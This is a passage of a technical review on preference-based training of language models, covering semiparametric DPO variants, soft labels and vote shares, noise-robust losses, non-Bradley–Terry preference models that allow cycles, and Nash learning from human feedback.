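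They also argue that losses that grow faster for badly misranked pairs suit models with limited capacity. On a dataset of human preferences, with a small adapter and a margin of 1, DPO reached 71.6% accuracy, IPO 94.5% and a cubic hinge loss 99.7%. The last figure probably measures fit to the training data, because human labels are too inconsistent for a model to predict 99.7% of them on unseen pairs. It is doubtful that a model should fit every label when some are wrong.

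### Estimating the link together with the policy

Kallus (2025), in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, recovers the size of the gaps as well as their signs by learning the link from the data. The starting assumption is that

p(y ≻ y') = F(r(y) − r(y')),

where the reward r is unknown and F is an unknown increasing function. As in the DPO derivation, the reward difference equals τh for the optimal policy, whatever F is. If the policy class contains that optimal policy, then

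p(y ≻ y') = F(τ h(y, y')).

Econometricians call this a single-index model. The prompt and the two responses affect the choice only through one number, here the log-ratio gap h, and an unknown curve turns h into a probability.

The data cannot determine τ in this model, because doubling every reward and stretching F to match would leave all the preference probabilities unchanged. Kallus therefore replaces the KL penalty with a limit on the KL divergence from the reference policy. After training, the developer multiplies all the gaps by a common factor, chosen so that the policy reaches that limit. This requires prompts but no further labels. For language models, Kallus approximates this step by mixing the logits of the trained and reference models at each token.

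Learning the gaps up to a common factor is enough, but this requires at least three responses. With only two, some link function can match any positive gap to the observed preference. With three responses A, B and C, the gap between A and C must equal the sum of the gaps between A and B and between B and C. If 80% of annotators prefer A to B, 80% prefer B to C, and 94% prefer A to C, an increasing link function requires the first two gaps to be equal, so the third must be twice as large. We can therefore determine the ratios between the gaps from the data without assuming that the link function is logistic.

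In general, Kallus requires that if one policy's gaps are an increasing function m of another's, the two policies imply the same rewards, up to scale and a constant for each prompt. Because gaps add up in both policies, m must satisfy m(u + v) = m(u) + m(v). If the data contain enough different triples of responses, the only increasing functions that satisfy this equation are straight lines through zero.

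### Three estimators

Profiled SPO (PSPO) finds the best nondecreasing link for each candidate policy and scores the policy by how well the two together fit the labels. To find the link, it sorts the comparisons by gap and averages neighboring labels wherever the win rate would otherwise fall as the gap rises. In practice, training alternates between refitting the link and updating the policy. Kallus proves that the ideal version converges to the optimal policy but gives no rate, and warns that the loss surface can be rough.

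Orthogonalized SPO (OSPO) estimates the link more smoothly, by averaging the labels of comparisons with similar gaps. Its objective is designed so that errors in the estimated curve have only a second-order effect on the policy. But the curve isn't constrained to increase. If training reversed every gap, a decreasing curve would fit the labels just as well, and the policy would favor the worst responses. OSPO checks afterwards whether larger gaps go with more wins and reverses the gaps if they don't.

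Ranking SPO (RSPO) avoids estimating the link function by evaluating recorded comparisons in pairs. If h₁ and h₂ are the winners' gaps over the losers in two comparisons, RSPO maximizes how often h₁ + h₂ is positive. When the policy gets one comparison wrong by 2, the sum is negative if the other gap is below 2, whereas an error of 0.1 makes the sum negative only if the other gap is below 0.1. The size of an error therefore matters, unlike in ordinary ranking accuracy.

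RSPO can need far more data than OSPO. For one class of complex policies, OSPO's error shrinks roughly as n^(−1/4) and RSPO's roughly as n^(−1/12), where n is the number of comparisons. Halving the error takes 16 times as much data for OSPO and about 4,000 times as much for RSPO.

RSPO's step-shaped objective also has no useful gradient, so the experiments used a logistic surrogate, log(1 + exp(−h₁ − h₂)). Kallus notes that the convergence theorem doesn't apply directly to the surrogate. Existing results can link the surrogate to the theorem, but in the worst case an excess surrogate loss of ε gives a policy error of order ε^(1/4).

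### Experiments with a wrong link

Kallus first tested the methods on simulated choices among ten actions, using a small neural network and 1,000 comparisons in each of 1,000 runs. The true link was the average of two logistic curves shifted by s in opposite directions. Annotators with a strong position bias would produce such a link if the responses were shown in random order. At s = 1.5, the action with the higher reward is preferred only 56% of the time when the rewards differ by 1, but 94% of the time when they differ by 2.

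At s = 0, where the link is logistic, all the methods did well. As s grew, average reward at a fixed KL divergence fell for DPO and for RSPO, which still used a logistic surrogate. PSPO did less well overall but hardly got worse as s grew. OSPO did best at every value of s, which shows that estimating the link need not hurt performance much even when the logistic function is correct.

The language model experiment used Qwen3-0.6B and 5,000 UltraFeedback prompts. The model wrote two responses to each prompt, and a separate reward model scored them. Kallus treated these scores as the true reward and used them to generate preferences with the same kind of shifted link. As in the simulation, the methods performed about equally well under the logistic link, and DPO fell behind as the link moved away from it. This time RSPO was the most stable of the new methods, while PSPO and OSPO were noisier.

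This is a small test, and Kallus advises reading the results qualitatively. Each run updated the policy 25 times on batches of 16 comparisons, so the policy updates used at most 400 of the 5,000 comparisons, although PSPO fitted its link to the whole dataset. Kallus repeated the experiment four times and evaluated the policies on 64 prompts. PSPO and OSPO also needed 5% of the logistic link mixed in to keep training stable.

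### The single reward that remains

All three estimators assume a scalar reward, and both experiments generated their labels from one. Even a flexible link cannot fit a preference cycle, or the triangle in which A is preferred to B, B to C, and A to C, each with probability 0.8. Pooling annotators with different tastes can therefore still bias the policy, even if the estimator learns the link accurately.

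The link must also be the same for every prompt. Annotators may judge factual answers reliably but judge poems less consistently, so that the same difference in reward gives a preference probability of 95% for the factual answers and 65% for the poems. Kallus considers a weaker assumption that allows this and requires only that a majority always prefers the response with the higher reward. But then the data identify only the signs of the reward differences, which generally do not determine the optimal policy.

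If the policy class does not contain the optimal policy, each estimator converges to its own best approximation. Kallus warns that this approximation may fit the preferences well and still be a worse policy than others in the class, as can happen with DPO when its policy has too few parameters.

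## Training on vote shares and estimated preference probabilities

Kallus keeps win-or-lose labels and learns the link function. A developer can also keep the logistic link and improve the labels, by replacing each 0 or 1 with an estimate p̂ of the preference probability. Researchers call such an estimate a soft label. The DPO loss on a pair then becomes the cross-entropy

L = −p̂ log σ(τh) − (1 − p̂) log σ(−τh).

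This is the population loss with an estimate in place of the true preference probability, so it is lowest where σ(τh) = p̂, or

h = (1/τ) log[p̂ / (1 − p̂)].

If four of five annotators prefer y, p̂ is 0.8 and the best gap is 1.39/τ. If the developer recorded only the majority's choice, the best gap would be infinite. It is also infinite if all five prefer y, because the vote share is then 1. In that case, Firth's penalty, which adds half a vote to each side, reduces the gap to 2.40/τ.

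Cho, Park and Lee (2024), in *VPO*, derive this kind of correction from a prior. Before any votes, they assume that the preference probability follows a beta distribution that is symmetric around one half. After v votes for y and v' for y', its average is

p̂ = (v + c) / (v + v' + 2c),

where a larger c pulls the estimate more strongly towards an even split. The best implied reward gap is log[(v + c)/(v' + c)], which is always finite. With c = 1, two Reddit comments with 15 and 14 votes get a p̂ of 0.52, and two with 101 and 9 votes get 0.91. Ordinary DPO treats both as certain wins.

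Vote shares add nothing if the dataset already lists every vote separately, because the average DPO loss over five labels, four of them for y, equals the cross-entropy at p̂ = 0.8. *Same Target, Different Basins* (2026) makes the same point about image classifiers, where drawing one person's vote at random for each pass has the same expected loss as training on the shares. On CIFAR-10H, a set of images with labels from many people, individual votes worked better than shares when each image had only a few votes, and equally well when the full distribution was available. The gain over majority labels therefore comes from keeping the minority's votes, which don't exist if each pair has only one annotator.

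### Which losses have a finite target

Label smoothing gives every recorded winner a target of 1 − ε instead of 1. When applied to DPO, it is called conservative DPO. If a share q of the labels favors y, the average target is ε + (1 − 2ε)q. At ε = 0.1, a unanimous pair has an implied reward gap of log 9, or 2.20, whether it received one vote or 500. A correction that adds a fixed number of votes, by contrast, has less effect as real votes accumulate.

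Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, start from a different assumption, that some process flips each correct label with a known probability ε below one half. With ℓ(u) for −log σ(u) and u for τh, their loss on a recorded win is

[(1 − ε) ℓ(u) − ε ℓ(−u)] / (1 − 2ε).

The corrected loss, averaged over random label flips, equals the DPO loss on the correct label. For a pair with a recorded share q and flip probability ε, the target becomes (q − ε)/(1 − 2ε), which corrects for the flips. At ε = 0.1, a share of 0.8 becomes 0.875.

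If q is above 1 − ε, however, the loss has no minimum, because the weight on the losing side is negative and the loss keeps falling towards minus infinity as the gap grows. On a unanimous pair, DPO's gradient fades as the gap grows, but the noise-corrected loss replaces the factor σ(−τh) in that gradient with σ(−τh) + ε/(1 − 2ε). At ε = 0.1, the new factor never drops below 0.125, so under plain gradient descent the gap grows in proportion to training time. Pairs with few labels often have q above 1 − ε. If everyone truly prefers y and 10% of labels are flipped, five recorded labels are still unanimous 59% of the time. Chowdhury and colleagues avoid the problem in their theory by assuming that the policy's parameters are bounded.

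Furuta and colleagues (2024), in *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels*, replace the winner's probability in the DPO loss with the weighted geometric average π(y)^p̂ π(y')^(1−p̂), and swap the exponents for the loser. The exponents combine into a single factor:

L = −log σ(τ(2p̂ − 1)h).

For any p̂ above one half, this loss falls as h grows, so the optimal gap is infinite whether the vote is 51% or unanimous. The soft label affects only how fast the gap grows. At the start of training, the gradient for a pair with p̂ = 0.55 is a tenth of the gradient for a unanimous pair.

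The table gives the best implied reward gap τh for five annotators, with ε = 0.1 where a method needs it.

| Training target | 3 of 5 votes | 4 of 5 votes | 5 of 5 votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority label | infinite | infinite | infinite |
| Vote share | 0.41 | 1.39 | infinite |
| Vote share, half a vote added to each side | 0.34 | 1.10 | 2.40 |
| Label smoothing | 0.32 | 1.05 | 2.20 |
| Noise-corrected loss | 0.51 | 1.95 | infinite |
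| Geometric averaging | infinite | infinite | infinite |

Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* describes a single setting for both label smoothing and the noise-corrected loss, a flip probability between 0 and 0.5. Raising this probability shrinks the gaps under label smoothing but widens them under the noise-corrected loss.

### Experiments with noisy labels and votes

Chowdhury and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large to continue film reviews in a positive tone, using a sentiment classifier's score as the true reward. They kept only pairs whose rewards clearly differed, labeled the continuation with the higher reward as the winner, and then flipped 40% of the labels. After 1,000 steps on 10,000 pairs, the noise-corrected loss reached an average reward of 0.99, the same as DPO on clean labels. DPO on the noisy labels reached 0.88, label smoothing 0.83 and IPO 0.82.

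The design favors the noise-corrected loss because the true preference is 1 for every pair, which makes an infinite gap the right target. With 60% of labels correct, DPO's implied gap is only 0.41. If smoothing used the same rate of 0.4, its target was 0.52 and its gap 0.08, because it softened labels that the flips had already softened. But these gaps don't fully explain the results. In two-stage training on the same task, smoothing the reward model's labels raised the average reward from 0.78 to 0.87, and the noise correction raised it to 0.94.

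The error rate in real dialogue data is unknown, so Chowdhury and colleagues chose ε = 0.1 based on the noise-corrected method's accuracy and used the same value for label smoothing. With Llama-2-7B, the noise-corrected loss improved the win rate over the starting model's by 51.2%, compared with 45.8% for DPO and 39.2% for label smoothing.

Cho and colleagues found the opposite order when they trained LLaMA 7B on pairs of Reddit comments, with τ = 0.1 for every method. They used GPT-4-Turbo to compare the trained models' responses to 805 general prompts with the model's responses before preference training.

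| Method | Win rate over the starting model |
|---|---|
| Noise-corrected loss, ε = 0.3 | 26.6% |
| DPO | 32.7% |
| IPO | 51.9% |
| Label smoothing, ε = 0.3 | 52.1% |
| DPO loss on vote shares, c = 1 | 55.4% |

DPO made this model worse, and its implied reward gap kept growing, while the gap levelled off under vote shares. Every method with a finite target did better than DPO, and the noise-corrected loss, which pushes harder than DPO, did worse, so most of the gain evidently came from having any finite target. Vote shares beat label smoothing by only 3.3 points, with a margin of error of about 1.6 points on each figure. On the smaller Pythia 2.8B, DPO did not have this problem, and vote shares raised the win rate only from 55.9% to 57.1%.

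The results of Furuta and colleagues fit this pattern less well. They trained PaLM 2-XS, a small language model, on soft labels from the larger PaLM 2-L, which also judged the results. On a dataset of everyday plans, such as the steps for going to see a film, the trained models' plans beat GPT-4's 66.2% of the time with DPO, 35.7% with cross-entropy on soft labels and 72.4% with geometric averaging. Yet cross-entropy best predicted, on average, which response the judge would prefer.

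Furuta and colleagues attribute the contrast to greedy decoding, in which the model always produces the most likely token. A policy can match the preference probabilities even when its most likely response has a low reward. Their example has 100 possible actions, a reward that rises steadily from the first action to the last, and labels from a Bradley–Terry model. Training with cross-entropy fits the data accurately, but the resulting policy gives the highest probability to a low-reward action that was common in the training data.

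With accurate rewards, the policy they compute is the exact solution of the KL-regularized problem at τ = 1, so that peak near the common action comes from the KL penalty, not from estimation error. A developer who wants the policy to move further can lower τ. Furuta and colleagues plot results at several values of τ for DPO and geometric averaging but not for cross-entropy, so part of cross-entropy's deficit may come from a τ that was too large for its smaller gaps.

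### Where the probabilities come from

The most direct way to estimate a preference probability is to have several annotators label each pair. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) describes a typical way to convert labels into votes for MultiPref, a dataset labeled by crowd workers and experts. A label of "clearly better" or "slightly better" counts as one full vote, and a tie counts as half a vote for each side.

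The resulting share depends on who votes and how carefully they do it. *Whose Gold?* (2026) reports large disagreement between pools of annotators on individual items, which comparisons of whole systems can hide. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) models a careless annotator as one who flips a coin. If a fifth of all labels are coin flips, a unanimous preference appears as a share of 0.9 and a preference of 0.8 appears as 0.74. Label smoothing at ε = 0.1 would move these shares further towards one half, while the noise-corrected loss at the same ε would restore the original values.

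A 4–1 split alone doesn't show whether the dissenting annotator made a mistake or has different tastes. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) replaces the constant flip rate with one that varies by example, still within a Bradley–Terry model. *RE-PO* estimates the probability that each label is correct and reweights the loss accordingly. Both approaches risk treating legitimate minority preferences as noise. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) instead treats the soft label as uncertain and trains the policy to withstand errors in it.

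Collecting several votes per pair is expensive, so developers often estimate preference probabilities with a model. Furuta and colleagues asked PaLM 2-L which of two responses was better and compared the probabilities of the tokens "(1)" and "(2)", averaging over both orders of the responses. On the original pairs in popular datasets, most of the resulting preference probabilities were between 0.95 and 1. If 95% of people preferred the winner, two people would agree about 90% of the time. Human agreement in such datasets is usually 60–75%, so the token probabilities mostly measured the model's own confidence rather than the share of people who would prefer the winner.

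Furuta and colleagues describe this calculation as assuming Bradley–Terry, but the resulting preferences need not fit that model. The judge takes both responses as input together, so its probabilities can form a cycle.

Probabilities from a reward model can't represent cyclic preferences. If p̂ = σ(r(y) − r(y')), the curl is zero on every triangle, whatever annotators prefer. A reward model fitted to the cycle of 2/3 preferences outputs 0.5 for all three pairs, and a policy can match those labels perfectly by staying at the reference. The policy's training loss then doesn't reveal the misfit, which occurred earlier, when the reward model was fitted.

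The Reddit votes have the same property. People vote on individual comments rather than pairs, so each comment has a single count. For two comments with counts v and v', the share v/(v + v') equals σ(log v − log v'), which is a Bradley–Terry model with log v as the score. Adding a constant c to each count only changes the score to log(v + c). Cho and colleagues' second dataset has GPT-4 ratings from 1 to 10, and they convert each rating r into a count of 2^r. Without the added constant, a one-point difference in rating always gives odds of 2 to 1. Experiments on these two datasets can therefore test bounded targets, but they can't test whether dropping the Bradley–Terry assumption helps.

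### Calibrating judges to preference distributions

A judge's output is a calibrated probability if, among the pairs to which it gives 0.8, annotators choose the favored response 80% of the time. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Judging with Confidence*, train judges to state such probabilities without assuming Bradley–Terry. When each pair has one label z, either 0 or 1, they reward the judge for a stated probability p̂ with

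1 − (p̂ − z)².

If the true preference probability is p, the expected reward is 1 − (p̂ − p)² − p(1 − p), which is highest when the judge's estimate p̂ equals p. The judge can therefore learn preference probabilities from single votes if it generalizes across similar pairs.

The experiments used Gemini-2.5-Flash, prompted with randomly chosen personas, as an artificial target population. They compared two ways to allocate 50,000 votes for training the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2. The test set contained 1,000 pairs with ten votes each.

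| Judge | Mean squared error | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, token probabilities | 0.116 | 0.129 |
| Same, rescaled after training | 0.084 | 0.083 |
| Imitation of vote shares, 5,000 pairs with 10 votes | 0.097 | 0.097 |
| Reinforcement learning, 50,000 pairs with 1 vote | 0.076 | 0.088 |

Spreading the votes over more pairs gave the lowest squared error. Li, Li and colleagues recommend this, though the training method changed along with the data. The rescaling, which divides the model's raw scores by one fitted number, gave slightly better calibration than any trained judge. Even the best judge's squared error corresponds to a typical miss of about 28 percentage points, partly from sampling noise in the ten votes.

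A judge can be well calibrated and still be useless as a source of soft labels. If responses appear in random order, a judge that always outputs 0.5 is perfectly calibrated, but a policy learns nothing from its labels. Errors in probabilities near 0 or 1 also matter more than the calibration figures suggest, because log-odds change steeply there. It is unclear how well these judges would match real people's judgments. *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (2026) cites earlier work in which language models generally predicted human disagreement poorly.

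A calibrated probability can't show whether people waver individually or firmly disagree with each other. *What a Calibrated Probability Hides* (Li, Song et al., 2026) points out that a scoring rule that compares one prediction with one person's choice gives the same average score in both cases.

They prove that predicting only the pooled distribution lowers the average log score by the mutual information between a person's choice and their underlying belief. If an option is chosen 80% of the time, this loss is zero when everyone has the same 0.8 probability of choosing it, and 0.50 when four-fifths of people firmly prefer it and one-fifth firmly prefer the other. Their method instead has the model list the beliefs people may hold, estimate how common each is, and predict the choices that go with it. On one set of opinion questions, its error in predicting each demographic group's answers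 was 44% lower than that of the best competing method. The method does not settle how a policy that gives everyone the same answer should weigh the groups.

### Agreement and strength of preference

The main objection to vote shares is that they measure how many people prefer a response, but not how strongly. Suppose users of a cooking assistant compare a short recipe, A, with a version that adds allergy warnings, B. A is one unit of benefit better than B for 80% of users and ten units worse for the other 20%, who have allergies. If everyone picks the version that is better for them, A's vote share is 0.8, and the implied reward gap that best fits this share is 1.39 in A's favor. But A leaves users 1.2 units worse off on average than B. Adding annotators would only make the estimate of 0.8 more precise, and the share would be the same if the allergic users lost a hundred units.

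Noise in people's choices makes the vote share depend partly on how strong their preferences are, but not enough to change which option wins here. If each person follows Bradley–Terry with these benefits as score differences, people in the first group choose A 73% of the time and people in the second group almost never do. The pooled share for A falls to 0.58, which is still a majority, because a group can never shift the share by more than its own size.

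DPO's target was always the population's preference probability, so ordinary DPO would reach the same gap of 1.39 with enough single labels from these users. Soft labels estimate that target more accurately, and the objection applies to comparisons as a source of data. However, Cho and colleagues describe a vote share as a measure of preference strength, which is right only if people perceive the same difference in quality and disagree because of noise. Grades such as "clearly better" would provide some of the missing information about strength, but the MultiPref conversion discards it.

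### What exact probabilities leave

Better labels remove the error of treating one vote, or a few unanimous votes, as certainty, but they don't make the preferences fit a single set of scores. Even exact labels wouldn't reduce the misfit in the triangle of 0.8 preferences or in the 2/3 cycle. The fitted scores would still depend on which pairs annotators compare, and soft labels give no information about responses outside the data. To match all three preferences in either triangle, a model has to predict each preference from both responses together.

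## Preference models without a single score

A general preference model takes a prompt and two responses and outputs p(y ≻ y') without first giving each response a score. The only requirement is that the answer doesn't depend on which response comes first:

p(y ≻ y') + p(y' ≻ y) = 1.

In a preference model without a single score per response, a response ties with a copy of itself, but the preferences for A over B and B over C place no limit on the preference for A over C. The model can also fit chance patterns in the data, so it needs more data than a model that gives each response one score.

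### Reading both responses together

The simplest design puts the prompt and both responses into one input and trains a language model to predict which response won. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2024) describes two versions. One adds a classification layer to the last token. The other prompts the model to act as an expert rater of summaries and output 1 or 2, and trains one token's raw score to be the log-odds of the preference.

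In both versions, the order of the responses affects the prediction. These language models process text from left to right, so how they process the second response can depend on the first, but not the reverse. Shuffling the order during training helps, but Zhang and colleagues say that the outputs remain highly asymmetric. Suppose the model gives A a 0.9 probability of being preferred when A comes first, and gives B a probability of 0.7 when B comes first. These add up to 1.6 instead of 1. The second prediction implies a probability of 0.3 for A, so averaging the two estimates for A gives (0.9 + 0.3)/2 = 0.6, which restores the symmetry. *Hypothesis Testing for Generalized Thurstone Models* (2025) uses this correction and proves that it doesn't change which single scores fit the preferences best.

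Averaging can also introduce a small error. Suppose the model's log-odds equal the true score gap plus a bonus of 2 for the response that comes first. If A scores 1 above B and B scores 1 above C, the averaged probabilities are 0.611 for A over B, 0.611 for B over C and 0.741 for A over C. These have a triangle curl of −0.15, even though the underlying scores fit Bradley–Terry. Averaging the log-odds instead would cancel the bonus exactly.

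### Giving each response a vector

The embedding model of Zhang and colleagues reads each response separately, as a reward model does, but outputs several numbers instead of one. In the smallest version, each response has a vector with two coordinates, (a, b), and the log-odds of preferring the first response to the second are

s(y, y') = a b' − b a'.

Swapping the responses reverses the sign of s, a property called skew-symmetry, so σ(s) always meets the requirement above. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces this kind of score to an older generalization of utility theory that allows cyclic preferences.

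The value of s is the product of the two vectors' lengths and the sine of the angle from the first vector to the second, measured counterclockwise. The model therefore favors a response over any other whose vector lies less than half a turn counterclockwise from its own. Three vectors spaced a third of a turn apart form a cycle:

A = (0.895, 0), B = (−0.447, 0.775), C = (−0.447, −0.775).

For A against B, s is 0.895 × 0.775 − 0 × (−0.447), or about 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2, so the preference is 2/3. The same calculation gives 2/3 for B over C and for C over A, a cycle that no single score can represent.

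Two coordinates are also enough for the triangle of 0.8 preferences. With A = (1, 0), B = (1, 1.386) and C = (0, 1.386), s is 1.386 for A over B, B over C and A over C.

Bradley–Terry is the special case in which every vector has the form (r, 1), since s is then r − r'. The absolute value of the triangle curl of three responses is twice the area of the triangle whose corners are their vectors. Under Bradley–Terry, these corners all lie on one line, so every such triangle has zero area.

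Larger versions add more pairs of coordinates and sum the pairs' contributions, each multiplied by a weight that the model computes from the prompt. Zhang and colleagues prove that enough coordinates can represent any preferences among K responses, and that K coordinates are enough when K is even. Their experiments used two to eight coordinates, but a language model can write far more than eight responses to a prompt, so the trained models still can't represent every possible set of preferences, though they are less restrictive than Bradley–Terry.

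Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) identify one such restriction in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*. Two coordinates can't represent a cycle of three responses together with a fourth that beats them all. The vectors in a cycle go all the way around the origin, but the fourth response can beat only those within half a turn of its own vector in one direction. Four coordinates can represent this case by using one pair for the cycle and the other for the winner. They also argue that for any fixed number of coordinates, some cycle can't be represented together with such a winner. This is true if the model must match the exact probabilities, but the example in the proof doesn't establish it beyond two coordinates. The example repeats the same circle in every pair of coordinates, when a single pair could represent that cycle and leave the others free for the winner.

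Their solution is a hybrid that adds an ordinary score to the skew-symmetric term:

s(y, y') = r(y) − r(y') + (skew-symmetric term).

A response with a high enough r then beats every member of any cycle. The two parts are meant to separate overall quality from cyclic preferences, but this works only if the vectors average zero. In one trained model they averaged about (0.13, −0.51), so the cyclic part was probably also ranking responses.

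In practice, both papers scale the vectors to length one to keep training stable, which slightly changes the relationship with Bradley–Terry. An exact match requires two-coordinate vectors to lie on a line, but those of length one lie on a circle, and no line passes through three different points on a circle. The two-coordinate version can therefore only approximate Bradley–Terry, by keeping the vectors close together and using a large weight. With four coordinates, the second pair can make up the remaining length, so an exact match is possible again as long as the score gaps are limited.

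### The cost of comparing many responses

Some training methods compare every response in a group with every other. The table shows how many times a language model must run to do this for K responses to one prompt.

| Model | K responses | K = 5 | K = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry reward model | K | 5 | 64 |
| Embedding model | K | 5 | 64 |
| Pair-reading model, one order | K(K − 1)/2 | 10 | 2,016 |
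| Pair-reading model, both orders | K(K − 1) | 20 | 4,032 |

The embedding model must still compute s for every pair, but that takes only a few multiplications. The pair-reading model also has longer inputs, since each contains two responses, but it can compare them directly. The embedding model has to reduce each response to a few numbers without access to the other, so it may miss a small difference that matters, such as one wrong digit in a calculation.

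### Accuracy on cyclic data

Zhang and colleagues built four small datasets of cyclic preferences from UltraFeedback, which rates responses for instruction following, honesty, truthfulness and helpfulness. They looked for sets of three responses to the same prompt in which the first beat the second on one criterion, the second beat the third on another, and the third beat the first. The embedding model reached 100% accuracy on all four datasets, while the Bradley–Terry model scored between 50.0% and 62.9%.

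Any ranking of three responses must get at least one preference in a cycle wrong, so the highest possible accuracy for Bradley–Terry is 67%. It came close to that limit on three of the datasets, though the paper describes its result as random guessing. The test is also weak evidence of how well the embedding model generalizes, because each dataset had only 216 to 363 examples, training made 50 passes through them, and the test used other comparisons from the same data. The result confirms that the embedding model can represent cycles, which already followed from the mathematics.

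These cycles exist because the criterion changes from one comparison to the next. Annotators could instead report that the criteria conflict. In *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026) give each option a separate utility for each objective and let annotators call two options equal or incomparable. They prove that with two or more objectives, no model that behaves sensibly for very large and very small differences in utility has a convex loss, so training may settle on a poor fit.

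Their own model drops the single score but keeps Bradley–Terry. When annotators pick a winner, the odds of choosing the first option over the second are the exponential of the summed utility differences, so their choices follow Bradley–Terry with the summed utility as the score. The model can represent conflicts between objectives but not cyclic preferences.

### Accuracy on ordinary data

The standard benchmarks for reward models measure how often a model ranks a good response above worse ones. Zhang and colleagues trained on about 80,000 comparisons and tested on RewardBench. Huang, Li and colleagues later retrained both kinds of model and their hybrid from the same base models, then tested them on the harder RewardBench 2. The table gives average accuracy.

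| Test and base model | Bradley–Terry | Embedding, 2 coordinates | Embedding, 4 coordinates | Hybrid, 2 coordinates and a score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, Gemma 2B | 74.9% | 80.3% | 80.4% | – |
| RewardBench, Llama 3.1 8B | 90.6% | 91.4% | 91.6% | – |
| RewardBench 2, Gemma 2B | 55.9% | 55.3% | 56.4% | 57.6% |
| RewardBench 2, Llama 3.1 8B | 70.1% | 70.1% | 69.7% | 71.0% |

Larger embeddings gave the best RewardBench results, 82.3% for Gemma and 91.9% for Llama. On RewardBench 2, the embedding model had almost no advantage over Bradley–Terry.

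A single score could get every item right on both benchmarks, so neither directly rewards a model for representing cycles. Each RewardBench prompt has one better and one worse response. Most RewardBench 2 prompts have one correct response among four, and the rest have several correct responses that should all rank above the incorrect ones. Cycles in the training data could still have distorted the Bradley–Terry scores, but the same data produced a gain of 7.4 points for the small model and only 1.3 for the large one. Added capacity or easier training explains that difference better than intransitive preferences do.

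The scale of the loss may also have contributed. Zhang and colleagues divided the embedding model's score by 0.1 before applying the logistic function, but the Bradley–Terry loss they give has no such factor. Huang, Li and colleagues divided every model's score by 0.1, and the advantage nearly vanished. Since the benchmark changed too, these results don't show how much of the original gain came from the scaling.

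The hybrid's gains over Bradley–Terry are small, at 1.7 points for Gemma and 0.9 for Llama. Removing one of its components, such as the weight computed from the prompt, changed the average by between −1.1 and +0.6 points. The paper emphasizes the hybrid's results on prompts with several correct responses, but there are only 102 of these, and the hybrid leads Bradley–Terry by two prompts for Gemma and one for Llama.

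Zhang and colleagues also used the preference models to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, with two sizes of preference model and two training methods. After three rounds, the policies trained with the embedding model had higher win rates in all four settings, as judged by GPT-4 Turbo. But they wrote longer responses, and once the benchmark corrected for length, the policies trained with Bradley–Terry did better in all four.

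### Unanimous labels and accidental cycles

When all the labels for a pair agree, cross-entropy training still pushes a general preference model's log-odds for that pair toward infinity. This happens even when three pairs have one label each and the labels form a cycle, where the Bradley–Terry fit stays finite.

Such a cycle can arise by chance among equally good responses. A model that fits the labels closely would then predict a strong cycle where annotators are indifferent. Gupta and Kumar described the cycles they found in language models' judgments as sparse noise, and a flexible model is the most likely to fit such noise.

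Vectors of length one keep the log-odds finite. With two coordinates, a weight of 1 and the division by 0.1, the log-odds can't exceed 10, which corresponds to a preference probability of 0.99995. The design sets this limit regardless of how many annotators agreed. A false preference near 1 does limited damage if the policy is trained on probabilities, as in IPO. However, the training method Zhang and colleagues propose maximizes average log-odds, so the objection that log-odds overvalue near-certain preferences also applies to it.

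### The price of flexibility

Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026), in *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?*, estimate how much the extra flexibility reduces accuracy when single scores are correct. They assume K responses, n labels for every pair, and preferences equal to one half plus a difference in scores. They compare estimating each pair's preference from its own n labels with estimating the scores from all the labels. Their upper bound on the largest error is greater for the first method by a factor that grows like √K.

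Upper bounds alone don't prove that the actual errors differ, but a direct calculation shows that they do when all the responses are equally good. In that case, the typical error is √(K/2) times as large when each pair is estimated separately as when scores are used. With ten responses and 100 labels per pair, the typical error is 5 percentage points for separate estimates and 2.2 for scores.

Separate estimates become more accurate than single scores when the scores fit badly enough. In the 2/3 cycle, the scores are off by 17 percentage points on every preference even with unlimited data, and separate estimates have a lower mean squared error once each pair has three labels. In the weak cycle that arose earlier from pooling two groups of annotators, the scores are off by only about 2 points, and separate estimates need about 180 labels per pair to do better. A neural network also shares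 information between pairs, so its penalty should be smaller than this calculation suggests, but preference datasets often have just one label per pair.

Formenti and colleagues also looked for errors in trained models. They trained five embedding models on different parts of UltraFeedback, using labels from a language model. Their average prediction was wrong on 24.3% of unseen pairs, and on 40.6% of the tenth of pairs where the models disagreed most. They then trained one policy to write responses that leave little room for disagreement between the models, and another to write alternatives that cause as much as possible. The share of generated pairs with both high disagreement and a wrong prediction rose from 4.4% to 9.6%. This made errors easier to find, even though the total share of wrong predictions fell from 34.3% with the untrained policies to 19.4%.

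Even a perfect table of preference probabilities doesn't always determine which response a policy should produce. In the triangle of 0.8 preferences, A beats both of the others and is the obvious choice. In the 2/3 cycle, for every response there is another that two-thirds of annotators prefer. A developer could choose by average win rate, which reduces each response to a single number again. Alternatively, the developer could look for a mixture of responses that no other policy beats on average, as Nash learning from human feedback does.

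## Nash learning from human feedback

Even when preferences form a cycle, there is always a mixture of responses that no policy beats on average. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, propose training the language model to produce such a mixture. They first fit a general preference model to the recorded comparisons. They then train the language model to write responses that, according to the preference model, beat those of another policy.

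### A game between two policies

Suppose two players each choose a policy, both policies answer the same prompt, and a randomly drawn annotator picks the better response. The first player's payoff is the probability of winning,

p(π ≻ π') = E[p(y ≻ y')], with y from π and y' from π',

and the second player's payoff is 1 − p(π ≻ π'). In a Nash equilibrium, neither player can gain by changing policy alone.

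Let v be the highest payoff that the first player can guarantee. By von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928, the second player has a policy that keeps the first player's payoff from exceeding v, and so can guarantee 1 − v. The two players have the same options, so the second player's best guarantee must also be v, which means v = 1 − v = 1/2. Some policy therefore wins at least half the time against every other policy. If both players use it, neither can gain by switching, so they are in equilibrium.

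The argument holds only if p(y ≻ y') + p(y' ≻ y) = 1, so a developer whose preference model takes both responses together as input must first correct the model's position bias.

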